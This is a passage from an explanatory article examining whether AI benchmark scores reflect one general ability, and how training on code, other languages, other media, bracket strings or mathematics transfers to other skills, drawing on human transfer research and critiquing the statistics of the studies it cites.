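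Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. With linear methods, which add up weighted inputs, the average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. The average did better than the three factors with tree methods, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, but these methods were less accurate overall. The three factors also helped to predict the other eight benchmarks, so the information missing from the average isn't specific to economic work. Zhu never hid all four economic benchmarks together, so we don't know how well exam scores alone would predict them.

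### How release dates inflate correlations

Newer models are better at almost everything, and this alone can make unrelated skills correlate. Suppose four models from 2024 take two tests, and their pairs of scores are the four combinations of 20% and 40%. Four models from 2026 take the same tests, and their pairs of scores are the four combinations of 60% and 80%. The correlation between the two tests is zero within each year but 0.8 across all eight models.

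Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Another includes only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for their ranking to differ from one test to another.

Several researchers have tried to remove the effect. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for major models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of the main benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance, which fell to 77% after he subtracted each benchmark's trend over time. A similar correction by Zhu reduced the main factor's share of the common variance from 75% to 60%, but with so few models, the uncertainty range for this change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point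 fall.

When Kearns corrected for the number of parameters in each model, the average correlation between problems fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He argues that the dominant factor in such studies is partly a stand-in for model size. In his preferred analysis, which includes size, three factors explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the variance replace the single factor that explained 72%. But that analysis also stretches the scores near the top and bottom of the scale. Stretching the scores without including size gave nearly the same split, so most of the change must come from the stretching.

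In all three studies, the scores remained positively correlated on average after the correction. But both the correlation that was removed and the correlation that remains are hard to interpret. As Zhu points out, release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time, including real ability, so removing the trend may remove some of what researchers want to measure. The remaining correlation may reflect budgets, since a developer with more money can afford to improve more skills than a rival releasing a model in the same month.

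### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI relies on the dominant dimension to combine dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and choose these numbers so that

score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

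fits the known results as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. The formula makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, which matters because the data contained only about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

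Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model, and that they chose it for simplicity. A single number still works well for many purposes. For example, their index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. But an index can summarize scores well even if nothing in the model corresponds to it.

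In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025), Epoch AI researcher Greg Burnham described two possible explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must improve each one separately. Scores would still rise together, because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

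The scores of the five models in the small table could arise in either world. In the deep world, model E has more of the general ability than model B. In the contingent world, E's developer bought mathematics problems, coding exercises and lawyers' time, while B's developer could afford little of any of these. The scores are the same in both cases, and so are all the correlations, components and loadings calculated from them, so no analysis of the table could show which world the models come from.

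An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Training model B on mathematics alone would raise its law score if one ability underlies both scores, but not if they rise together for some other reason. Controlled experiments on mathematics training are therefore better evidence about transfer than any number of factor studies.

Burnham thinks AI has resembled each world at different times. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any person at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

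The first component explained about half the variance in his data, and he also looked at what remained. The second component had positive weights for benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weights for video and image understanding and very hard mathematics. A colleague recognised that this pattern described Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was among the five lowest. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern. Claude models did better at coding than their overall capability predicted and worse at identifying where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

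In a purely deep world a developer could not produce such a profile, because there would be only one ability to improve. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham counts this as a little evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is weak because the second component was barely larger than chance would produce, and he had to estimate many missing scores from the available ones. The same pattern would also appear if one ability accounted for most of a model's performance and specialised training added the rest.

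He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks for particular industries stronger evidence, because it would be wasteful if general training were enough. Even this isn't conclusive, since developers may buy specialised tasks and then find that the training also helps elsewhere.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. This reduces the effect of release date because each analysis compares models released close together.

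| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that until early 2024 developers used much the same method, training ever larger networks on more text, so their models differed mainly in scale. Developers then began to specialise, and the last period brought *reasoning models* such as o1, which improved more on hard mathematics than on general knowledge.

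The most striking figure, the fall to 64%, is also the least reliable because the last period has only four models. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, because so few data points always line up to some extent. Krakauer notes that four models are too few for a statistical test and that the second factor he sees in that period is only suggestive.

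The earlier part of the decline has better support. When a fifth benchmark, on graduate-level science, is included, the share falls from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Specialisation could explain this drop, but so could models approaching the maximum score on a benchmark. As they do, the differences between their scores shrink and chance accounts for more of what remains, which lowers correlations even if one ability underlies every score.

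Krakauer also reports that after he removed the first component, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off in which models improve at one kind of task partly at the expense of another. However, the first component weighted all five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that scores above its own average on one test must score below that average on at least one other. For five tests, this arithmetic alone produces an average correlation of −0.25.

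There is little sign that the general factor has collapsed. If it had been breaking up in late 2024, it should have been weak by July 2026, but Zhu found 79% then on a broader set of 12 benchmarks. That figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the benchmarks differ and Zhu's models cover a wider range of dates.

### Correlated abilities in people

The first component of human mental test scores typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to Krakauer, which is less than in most studies of language models. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what it represents. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability if each test draws on many small skills and different tests share some of them. For instance, if two tests each depend on a random half of 1,000 unrelated skills, they will share about 250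 of their 500 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

A third possibility, between Burnham's two worlds, is that different tasks share some skills. An exam in law and one in mathematics may both require a model to read a long question, keep track of conditions and check an answer. Training on one would then help with the other, but only through those shared skills.

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had reached a similar view of training in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901), concluding that practice in one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have elements in common. They trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles much more accurately, then tested them on other shapes and sizes. On different shapes of about the same size, people improved less than half as much as they had on the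 practised rectangles.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many later experiments. In *Working Memory Training in Typically Developing Children* (2017), they found that memory exercises improved performance on similar memory tasks by 0.46 standard deviations, but on more distant skills, such as mathematics and reasoning, by only 0.12. An effect of 0.12 would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Effects were smaller in the better-designed experiments. *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016) reports a larger overall effect of 0.34 for chess lessons, but few of those experiments gave the comparison group another engaging activity, so excitement or extra attention may explain some of the gain.

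*Cognitive and Academic Benefits of Music Training with Children* (2020) found that the measured effect of music training depended heavily on study design. The effect was about 0.2 in experiments that neither assigned children at random nor gave the comparison group an alternative activity, but close to zero in experiments with better designs.

Other researchers are less pessimistic. *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (Jacky Au and colleagues, 2015) combined 20 studies of one demanding memory exercise and found a gain of 0.24 standard deviations on reasoning tests. A few weeks of practice may also be too little to change a general ability. Schooling lasts far longer, and *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, 2018) estimates that each additional year raises IQ by between one and five points. But school teaches many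 different skills, so a higher IQ score doesn't necessarily mean that the general factor has risen. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary tested this in 2015 on people who had taken the same intelligence test at ages 11 and 70, and the best explanation was that education had improved particular skills directly.

So people show a strong general factor but weak far transfer. Someone who is good at chess is somewhat more likely to be good at mathematics, but chess lessons do little to teach mathematics. The general factor in AI scores therefore can't establish that training a model on one task will improve it at very different ones. Such improvement is still possible, because a language model's training covers far more material than any course and changes the whole network.

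### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, believes that models generalise far worse than people do. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called this their most fundamental problem. He was trying to explain why models did so well on benchmarks yet made elementary mistakes in use. For example, a model might fix one bug but introduce another, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

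Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks that models are a more extreme version of the first. He also suspects that developers choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind. Scores would rise this way in Burnham's contingent world.

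The research on chess and music, which shows people generalising poorly, is compatible with Sutskever's view. It measures whether one skill improves another, while he is mainly concerned with how much experience a learner needs to acquire a new skill. His example is a teenager who learns to drive after about ten hours of practice. A teenager could learn that quickly even if knowing chess didn't help.

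Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving. But he argues that people also learn mathematics and programming from little data, and that these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He supports this by comparing examples and does not measure how large the gap is.

### What ARC-AGI-3 adds

To learn more about the dominant dimension, Burnham suggested finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether its scores correlate with those on other benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, comes close to being such a benchmark. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system for playing these games, 25 of the games are public and 110 are unreleased. Its designers also took care to make the games different from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program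 could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

The designers' view of language models was close to Burnham's contingent world. They argued that models reason well only in fields that their training covered and where answers could be checked exactly. As evidence that developers' training data included the older ARC puzzles, the designers cited a run in which Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour numbering, although nobody had mentioned the numbering or the name of the test.

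At first the results fitted this view, since models that had improved at mathematics, coding and the older puzzles scored close to zero on the new games. But ARC Prize's results page lists later scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Models with similar scores on the older puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 can have very different scores on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The order of the models is still much the same on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across the nineteen models released between July and November 2026 that have both scores. Rank correlation only compares the order of the models, so it can be high even when models next to each other in the ranking are 70 points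 apart. The correlation is also weak evidence for one underlying ability, because the same foundation designed both tests and a developer that trains for one may well train for the other.

The scoring rule makes the rise look more abrupt than it was. As The Decoder explains, the score on each level is calculated by dividing the human number of actions by the model's and squaring the result, capped at 100%. A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. There also seems to be a real threshold. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games, but found that once a leading model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

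A low benchmark score may reflect the constraints of the test, such as how much a model can keep track of, as well as a lack of skill. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents software that has a model write down a game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this software and 13% without it. The team reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, but that can hardly explain a difference this large. The network was the same in both cases, so some of the ability was there before the score rose.

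In March, François Chollet said that any rapid improvement on the ARC-AGI-3 games would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. GPT-6 Astra did well at the games, but R&D World reported that it came only third on Artificial Analysis's broad index of benchmarks, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5.1, so that model may have been just as good at the games.

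The results are evidence against a simple version of Sutskever's claim, since the best models now master an unfamiliar game of this type in fewer actions than most people. But his broader claim concerns all the experience that went into a skill, including training. Testing it would require knowing how many similar games each model was trained on, and developers have not published this.

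## How much does learning from one kind of data help with another?

Researchers can measure transfer most precisely in pre-training. They train identical networks on different data and compare their *prediction error*, which is high when a network assigns a low probability to the text that comes next. In these experiments, other data helps most when data for the task itself is scarce. As task data becomes plentiful, other data helps less and can even increase the error. Larger networks usually gain more from other data and are hurt less by it.

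### From English to Python

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues proposed measuring transfer as an amount of data. They trained some networks only on Python code, and pre-trained others on ordinary text before training them on Python. The *effective data transferred* is the extra Python that a network trained only on Python would have needed to match a pre-trained network of the same size. For example, if a pre-trained network predicts Python as well after one million characters of it as a Python-only network does after 100 million, the effective data transferred is 99 million characters.

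For a wide range of network sizes, a simple formula described the results:

*D*(transferred) = *k* × *D*(Python)^α × *N*^β,

where *D*(Python) is the number of characters of Python in the second stage and *N* is roughly the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, *k* = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a network with 100 million parameters and one million characters of Python, the effective data transferred is 19,000 × (1 million)^0.18 × (100 million)^0.38. This is about 19,000 × 12 × 1,100, or 250 million characters. Adding the real Python gives 251 million, so pre-training has multiplied the effective data by about 250.

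| Parameters | Characters of Python | Effective data transferred | Pre-training multiplies the data by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 million | 104 million | 105 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 250 million | 251 |
| 100 million | 10 million | 379 million | 39 |

By this formula, making the network ten times larger increases the effective data transferred from the same text about as much as collecting 100 times more Python. But the multiplier falls quickly as the amount of real Python grows. The formula is approximate. For a 40-million-parameter network and 300,000 characters of Python, it gives a multiplier of about 475, while Hernandez and colleagues, who plotted this case, put it at about 1,000.

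Some of the transfer probably comes from English inside the programs, such as comments and function names. Hernandez and colleagues also worried that their text contained stray Python. Before any training on Python, their larger networks performed as if Python had made up about 0.3% of the text. If stray Python explained the whole effect, adding Python equal to another 0.3% of the text should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data rose 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the effect was real transfer.

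Hernandez and colleagues then replaced half of the text with code in other programming languages. This raised *k* to 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096, while β stayed at 0.38. For the network with 100 million parameters and one million characters of Python, the effective data transferred rises from 250 million characters to about 870 million. They had expected a larger gain from data so similar to Python, and concluded that it is best to train on the target data where possible.

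The formula applies only when the network has at most a tenth of the Python it needs to come within about 1% of its best performance. Pre-training could hurt performance when Python was plentiful. With more than 100 million characters of Python, networks with one million parameters did better without pre-training. Small pre-trained networks failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a network trained from scratch could make good use of. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*, because the parameters seem to have hardened and no longer adapt well. They did not check whether better training settings would fix it, and they note that large networks may behave differently.

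Their formula also leaves out the amount of pre-training. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses one that includes it:

error = *E* + (*G* + *A* / *p*^*a*) / *f*^*b*,

where *p* is the amount of pre-training data, *f* is the amount of data for the new task, and the other letters are constants. With unlimited pre-training, the term containing *A* vanishes but *G* remains, and only data for the new task can reduce the error that *G* causes. Bob's fondness for newsletters would add to *G* in a spam filter, because no amount of other people's mail would reveal it.

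### What code does for other skills

Developers pre-train general chatbots on a lot of code. It made up 4.5% of the data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, according to Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?* They trained 64 networks to test how training on code affects performance on other tasks. In one experiment, they trained six 470-million-parameter networks on 200 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) each, varying only the share of code. The table gives changes relative to a network trained without code, so +3.4% would turn a score of 50 into 51.7.

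| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | Knowledge of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | Gains mostly kept | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

The total amount of data was fixed, so every token of code replaced a token of text. This explains the loss of knowledge, since programs contain few facts about history or geography. The gain in reasoning is more impressive because the networks that improved were trained on less ordinary language.

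The order of the data also mattered. Networks trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of mostly text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than networks trained only on text. Training on an equal mixture of code and text throughout gave a gain of only 3.2%. The best compromise between reasoning and knowledge was to start with an equal mixture and continue with mostly text, which improved reasoning by 8.2% and knowledge by 4.1%. The mostly-text stage still included 10% code, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of training on code first.

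Aryabumi and colleagues also had a language model compare answers to 200 open-ended prompts. Networks trained with code won by 6.6 percentage points, or about 13 answers, which could easily be chance. The quality of the code had a clearer effect. In networks trained only on code, replacing a tenth of the code with specially written and formally checked Python problems raised reasoning scores by 9%.

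*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also found a benefit from moderate amounts of code, but it may be limited to certain skills. Models with 4.2 billion parameters could be trained on up to 50% Python without getting worse at language tasks, and they improved greatly at one kind of task, keeping track of a changing situation. Code may help with this because predicting the next line of a program often requires knowing the current value of each variable. The gains were less clear when the text collection already contained some code, so a little code may provide much of the benefit.

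*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) compares finished models statistically and finds that those trained on more than about 20–25% code tend to do better at programming but worse on language benchmarks. It puts the best balance at 15–25% code. Finished models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it roughly agrees with the best share of code in Aryabumi and colleagues' table.

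Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from code in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They trained networks on a fixed computing budget, spending up to 5% of it on code before switching to text. These networks never predicted text better than networks trained on text alone with the same budget, and they rarely scored higher on benchmarks. The networks were small and were trained on much less code than those of Aryabumi and colleagues, so both results may be right. A little code at the start seems to do little, while a larger amount can improve some kinds of reasoning but worsen others. All these results concern learning to predict code, not reinforcement learning on it.

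### Languages that help and hinder each other

A developer who wants one model to handle many languages has to know whether they will help each other. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied this with 774 training runs. They trained one network on a target language alone for 42 billion tokens, then trained another on equal amounts of the target and a second language until it predicted the target equally well. If the bilingual network needed *b* billion tokens in total, its transfer score is

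(2 × 42 − *b*) / 42.

| Tokens the bilingual network needed | Tokens in the target language | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 63 billion | 31.5 billion | +0.5 |
| 84 billion | 42 billion | 0 |
| 105 billion | 52.5 billion | −0.5 |

A score of zero means that the second language neither reduced nor increased the amount of text needed in the target language. The developer still benefits, because the model gains a second language without a larger network.

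The scores form a table of 38 by 38 languages, or 1,444 entries. Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than 100 of these directly. They estimated the rest from the results of taking a network trained on many languages and training it further on just one. In tests on pairs they had measured, the estimates explained 85% of the variation, so the broad patterns are more reliable than any single entry.

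| Languages | Effect of training on them together |
|---|---|
| Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese; Swedish and Norwegian; Indonesian and Malay | Clear help |
| French and Spanish; Russian and Ukrainian | Much the same in both directions |
| Chinese and Farsi; Russian and Vietnamese | Very different in the two directions |
| English as a source for Chinese | Interference, which shrinks in larger networks |
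| Urdu or Pashto with any other language studied | Strong interference |

English was among the five most helpful source languages for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16, although English gained less from other languages than they gained from it. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return (correlation −0.11). Languages that share both a script and a language family were the main exception.

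Sharing a script mattered more than belonging to the same language family. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Longpre and colleagues think this is because languages with the same alphabet can share pieces of words. If so, much of the transfer depends on the written form of the text, and less on grammar or meaning. Even with a shared script, the average was negative, so most pairs did not save data.

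When one network learns many languages, help and interference between them nearly cancel out. Longpre and colleagues estimate that covering four times as many languages at the same quality requires a network 1.4 times larger and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs 32% less text, which is positive transfer. But training the larger network on all that text takes about 3.8 times as much computing power. Training four separate networks would take four times as much, so the main advantage of combining the languages is having one network instead of four.

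Something like ossification also appeared when a multilingual network was trained further on a single language. It had lower error at first than a network trained from scratch, but with two billion parameters, the network trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The head start is therefore valuable for Swahili, which had only 770 million tokens in this collection, but temporary for English, which had 2.8 trillion.

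### From competition to synergy

Speech, images and text have even less in common on the surface than two languages do, but a network can learn them all with the same objective if software first converts each recording or picture into a sequence of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 250 such experiments with text, speech, images, code, molecules and some combinations of these.

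They compared a network trained on two media with two networks of the same size, each trained on one of them. The joint network saw as much of each medium as the separate networks did. If it did worse than they did on average, the media were in *competition*. If it did better, there was *synergy*. Aghajanyan and colleagues described the result with the formula

joint error = average of the separate errors − *C* + *A* / *N*^*a* + *B* / *D*^*b*,

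where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens from both media together, and the other letters are constants for each pair of media. *C* is the most that shared information can save. The last two terms are the costs of competition, and they shrink as the network and the data grow.

Suppose *C* is 0.10. In a small network, the penalties might add up to 0.15, which makes the joint error 0.05 higher than the average of the separate errors. In a larger network with more data, the penalties might fall to 0.06, which makes the joint error 0.04 lower than that average. The *competition barrier* is the point in between where the penalties equal *C* and the joint error equals the average.

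Aghajanyan and colleagues used experiments on networks of up to 6.7 billion parameters to predict that crossing the barrier for speech and text would take the least compute with a network of 28.35 billion parameters trained on 45.12 billion tokens. They then trained a network of 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. This success is notable because they made the prediction before training the larger network, and because one network beat two with twice as many parameters in total.

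The pattern of training suggests that competition comes partly from limited capacity. In one run, a network with 2.7 billion parameters stopped improving at speech for about 15,000 steps, although its average error over both media kept falling. Larger networks had fewer such pauses. This fits the earlier example of a one-parameter network, where adding a second parameter removed the conflict between English and Spanish letters.

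The formula is weaker evidence that scale always turns competition into synergy. As *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, the formula holds the benefit constant. The competition terms shrink towards zero with scale, so any pair with a positive *C* must cross the barrier at some size. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this beyond 6.7 billion parameters only for speech and text, and the barriers they give for other pairs are extrapolations.

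The formula also assumes equal amounts of both media and gives only their average error, so it can't show whether speech helps text more than text helps speech. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) fits a separate number for each direction and allows for unequal amounts and repeated data. Its formula predicted new results better than versions without these features, so media, like languages, need more than one number per pair.

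### Brackets before English

The most extreme tests use data with no meaning. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained networks on strings of brackets before training them on English. In the version that worked best, every bracket that opens must eventually close, but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. To predict such a string, a network has to remember which brackets are still open.

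A network with one billion parameters, trained only on English, reached a certain error after 1.63 billion tokens. When it trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets first, it reached the same error after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each token of brackets therefore replaced about 17 tokens of English.

Several comparisons suggest that the structure of the brackets mattered. In smaller networks, random strings increased the later error on English, and extra English helped less than the brackets did. Strings that imitated the frequencies of short bracket sequences, without following the rule, also did worse than real bracket strings. Too many brackets were harmful, and the best amount for the small networks was about 30 million tokens.

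To see what carried over, Hu and colleagues looked at *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that draw on earlier tokens. They identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets, trained the network on English, and then disabled the other half. The network did better with the bracket heads than with a random half, so it was evidently still using them. Hu and colleagues believe training on brackets teaches a network to handle nested structure, which it then uses for grammar.

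The later paper *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports similar gains from small amounts of abstract data in networks of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but questions this explanation. Transferring only some of a network's layers showed that attention layers mattered most for learning code, while the layers that process each token separately mattered most for English.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested networks of up to seven billion parameters. The networks trained for 500 steps on artificial data, then for 10,000 or more on ordinary data. With three billion parameters, this saved at least 21 billion training tokens. Across four mixtures of ordinary data, training first on brackets raised benchmark scores by an average of 1.3 points at that size, while 500 extra steps on ordinary data made almost no difference.

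But better benchmark scores did not consistently come with better judgements of grammar. Scores improved only with artificial data that also improved *long-range retrieval*, such as repeating a list of nouns from much earlier in a text. This would explain why brackets help, since closing a bracket requires finding the one that opened it. Retrieval is useful for many tasks, but this would be a narrower kind of transfer than learning grammar. The gain persisted when the ordinary data contained 13 times as much mathematics, but collapsed without text from the web.

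Stern and colleagues, whose experiments with code also included brackets and other artificial data, are more sceptical. They reproduced an earlier 5.4% improvement in a measure of prediction error from training on simulated grids of cells that change by a fixed rule. When they changed the random values that the network's parameters start from, results improved both with and without artificial data, but the network trained only on English improved more, which closed the gap. Part of the apparent transfer may therefore have come from the artificial data compensating for poor starting values.

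With better starting values, artificial data still helped when networks had only 50 or 100 million tokens of English, but the advantage was gone by one billion. These tests added the artificial data to the English. When the two had to share a fixed amount of computation, the artificial data never reduced the error. Even training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of English worked better than training on brackets. The networks also forgot the artificial data once they moved on to English. Mixing it in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve their performance on English.

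The compute used for the artificial data can't explain the disagreement, because 500 steps is little training compared with 21 billion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues used larger networks and measured success mainly by benchmark scores, whereas Stern and colleagues trained networks of at most 881 million parameters and focused on prediction error. According to Stern and colleagues, Yamaguchi and colleagues also did not vary the starting values. Repeating the experiment at three billion parameters with better starting values would show how much of the saving comes from transfer. For now, the evidence that brackets help when English is scarce is much stronger than the evidence that they help a model trained on trillions of tokens.

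### Prediction error and whole tasks

The studies of Python, languages and media all measure error in predicting the next token. This makes their results precise, but prediction error is only loosely related to useful skill. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens and any wrong one breaks it. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time, with independent mistakes, writes a working program 37% of the time. At 99.99%, it succeeds 90% of the time, although its accuracy on each token has hardly changed. A model could also reduce its average error a good deal by getting better at predicting comments and layout, without writing any more working programs.

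The average error can also hide that one skill improved while another got worse. In Aryabumi and colleagues' experiment, training on data that was 25% code made networks better at reasoning and worse at recalling facts.

Benchmark scores are closer to what people want from a model, but the benchmarks in the studies of code and artificial data mostly involve choosing an answer, giving a short one or completing a single function. They provide little evidence about work that takes many steps, where a model has to notice and correct its own mistakes. Such skills depend heavily on the later stages of training, and Hernandez and colleagues caution that their formula may not hold for reinforcement learning.

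## Does training on mathematics and code improve other abilities?

After pre-training, developers train models further on mathematics and code, partly because a program can check the answers. This often makes a model better at other tasks that require working through steps, such as logic puzzles and science questions. The evidence of improvement in law, finance and medicine is much weaker, and some models get worse at tasks outside their training. Part of the measured gain comes from abilities the model already had, or from learning to give answers in the format a test requires.

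### The same problems, learned in two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Alibaba's base model Qwen3-14B-Base solely on 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, trying each problem 16 times and earning a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by imitating solutions that had correct final answers and came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

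They then tested both copies on three groups of benchmarks, with four in each group. "Other reasoning" covers science, coding, planning and medical exams. "Non-reasoning" covers conversation about a text, following instructions, spotting made-up claims and common sense about time.

| Average score | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
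| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The paper prints 60.0 for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four individual scores average 51.0.

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but imitation more than halved the average non-reasoning score. Some of that loss probably reflects how the model answered. On HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether a text contains made-up claims, the imitating copy's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. It had also learned to reason aloud like its teacher. When Huan and colleagues asked it for a short resignation email, its output was full of words like "Wait" and "Alternatively".

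Models from other developers showed a similar pattern. All nine models in the comparison that had learned by imitation got worse on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning improved. But most of the imitation models started from versions that already followed instructions well, whereas the reinforcement learning models started from base models, which had more room to improve.

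*On-policy* training, in which the model learns from answers it has generated itself, may matter more for transfer than reinforcement learning does. A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the transfer to on-policy training, which worked with both rewards and supervised learning. Ordinary imitation uses answers from another source, which change the model more.

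Imitation can also transfer better than Huan and colleagues' result suggests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that performance in other domains can fall early in training, then recover and improve, so stopping early can make imitation look worse than it is. Huan and colleagues trained their imitating copy for only one and a half passes through its data. The quality of the solutions and the ability of the starting model also affect how well imitation transfers.

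### What the Transferability Index measures

To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a *Transferability Index*. For each benchmark, they calculate the relative gain:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before.

The index for a group of benchmarks is then

index = 100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

An index of 100 means that a model made the same relative improvement on the other tasks as in mathematics. A negative index means that it got worse on the other tasks while improving at mathematics.

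The problem is that relative gains can be enormous when the starting score is low. These are the four "other reasoning" scores for the copy that used reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 35% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 37% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 511% |

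The average relative gain is 148%, compared with 176% in mathematics, which gives an index of 84, although the paper reports 79.6. Without ACPBench, the average gain falls to 26% and the index to 15. Excluding ACPBench also lowers the imitating copy's index, from 86 to about zero.

ACPBench is a doubtful measure of transfer here. Huan and colleagues used only its multiple-choice questions, which have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The starting model scored 10.7%, which suggests that it often failed to state a choice properly. The researchers also trained a third copy of the model to imitate answers that the teacher had written without extended reasoning. Its mathematics score rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, but its ACPBench score rose to 69.3, higher than that of either other copy. Learning how to answer the questions would explain this better than learning to plan.

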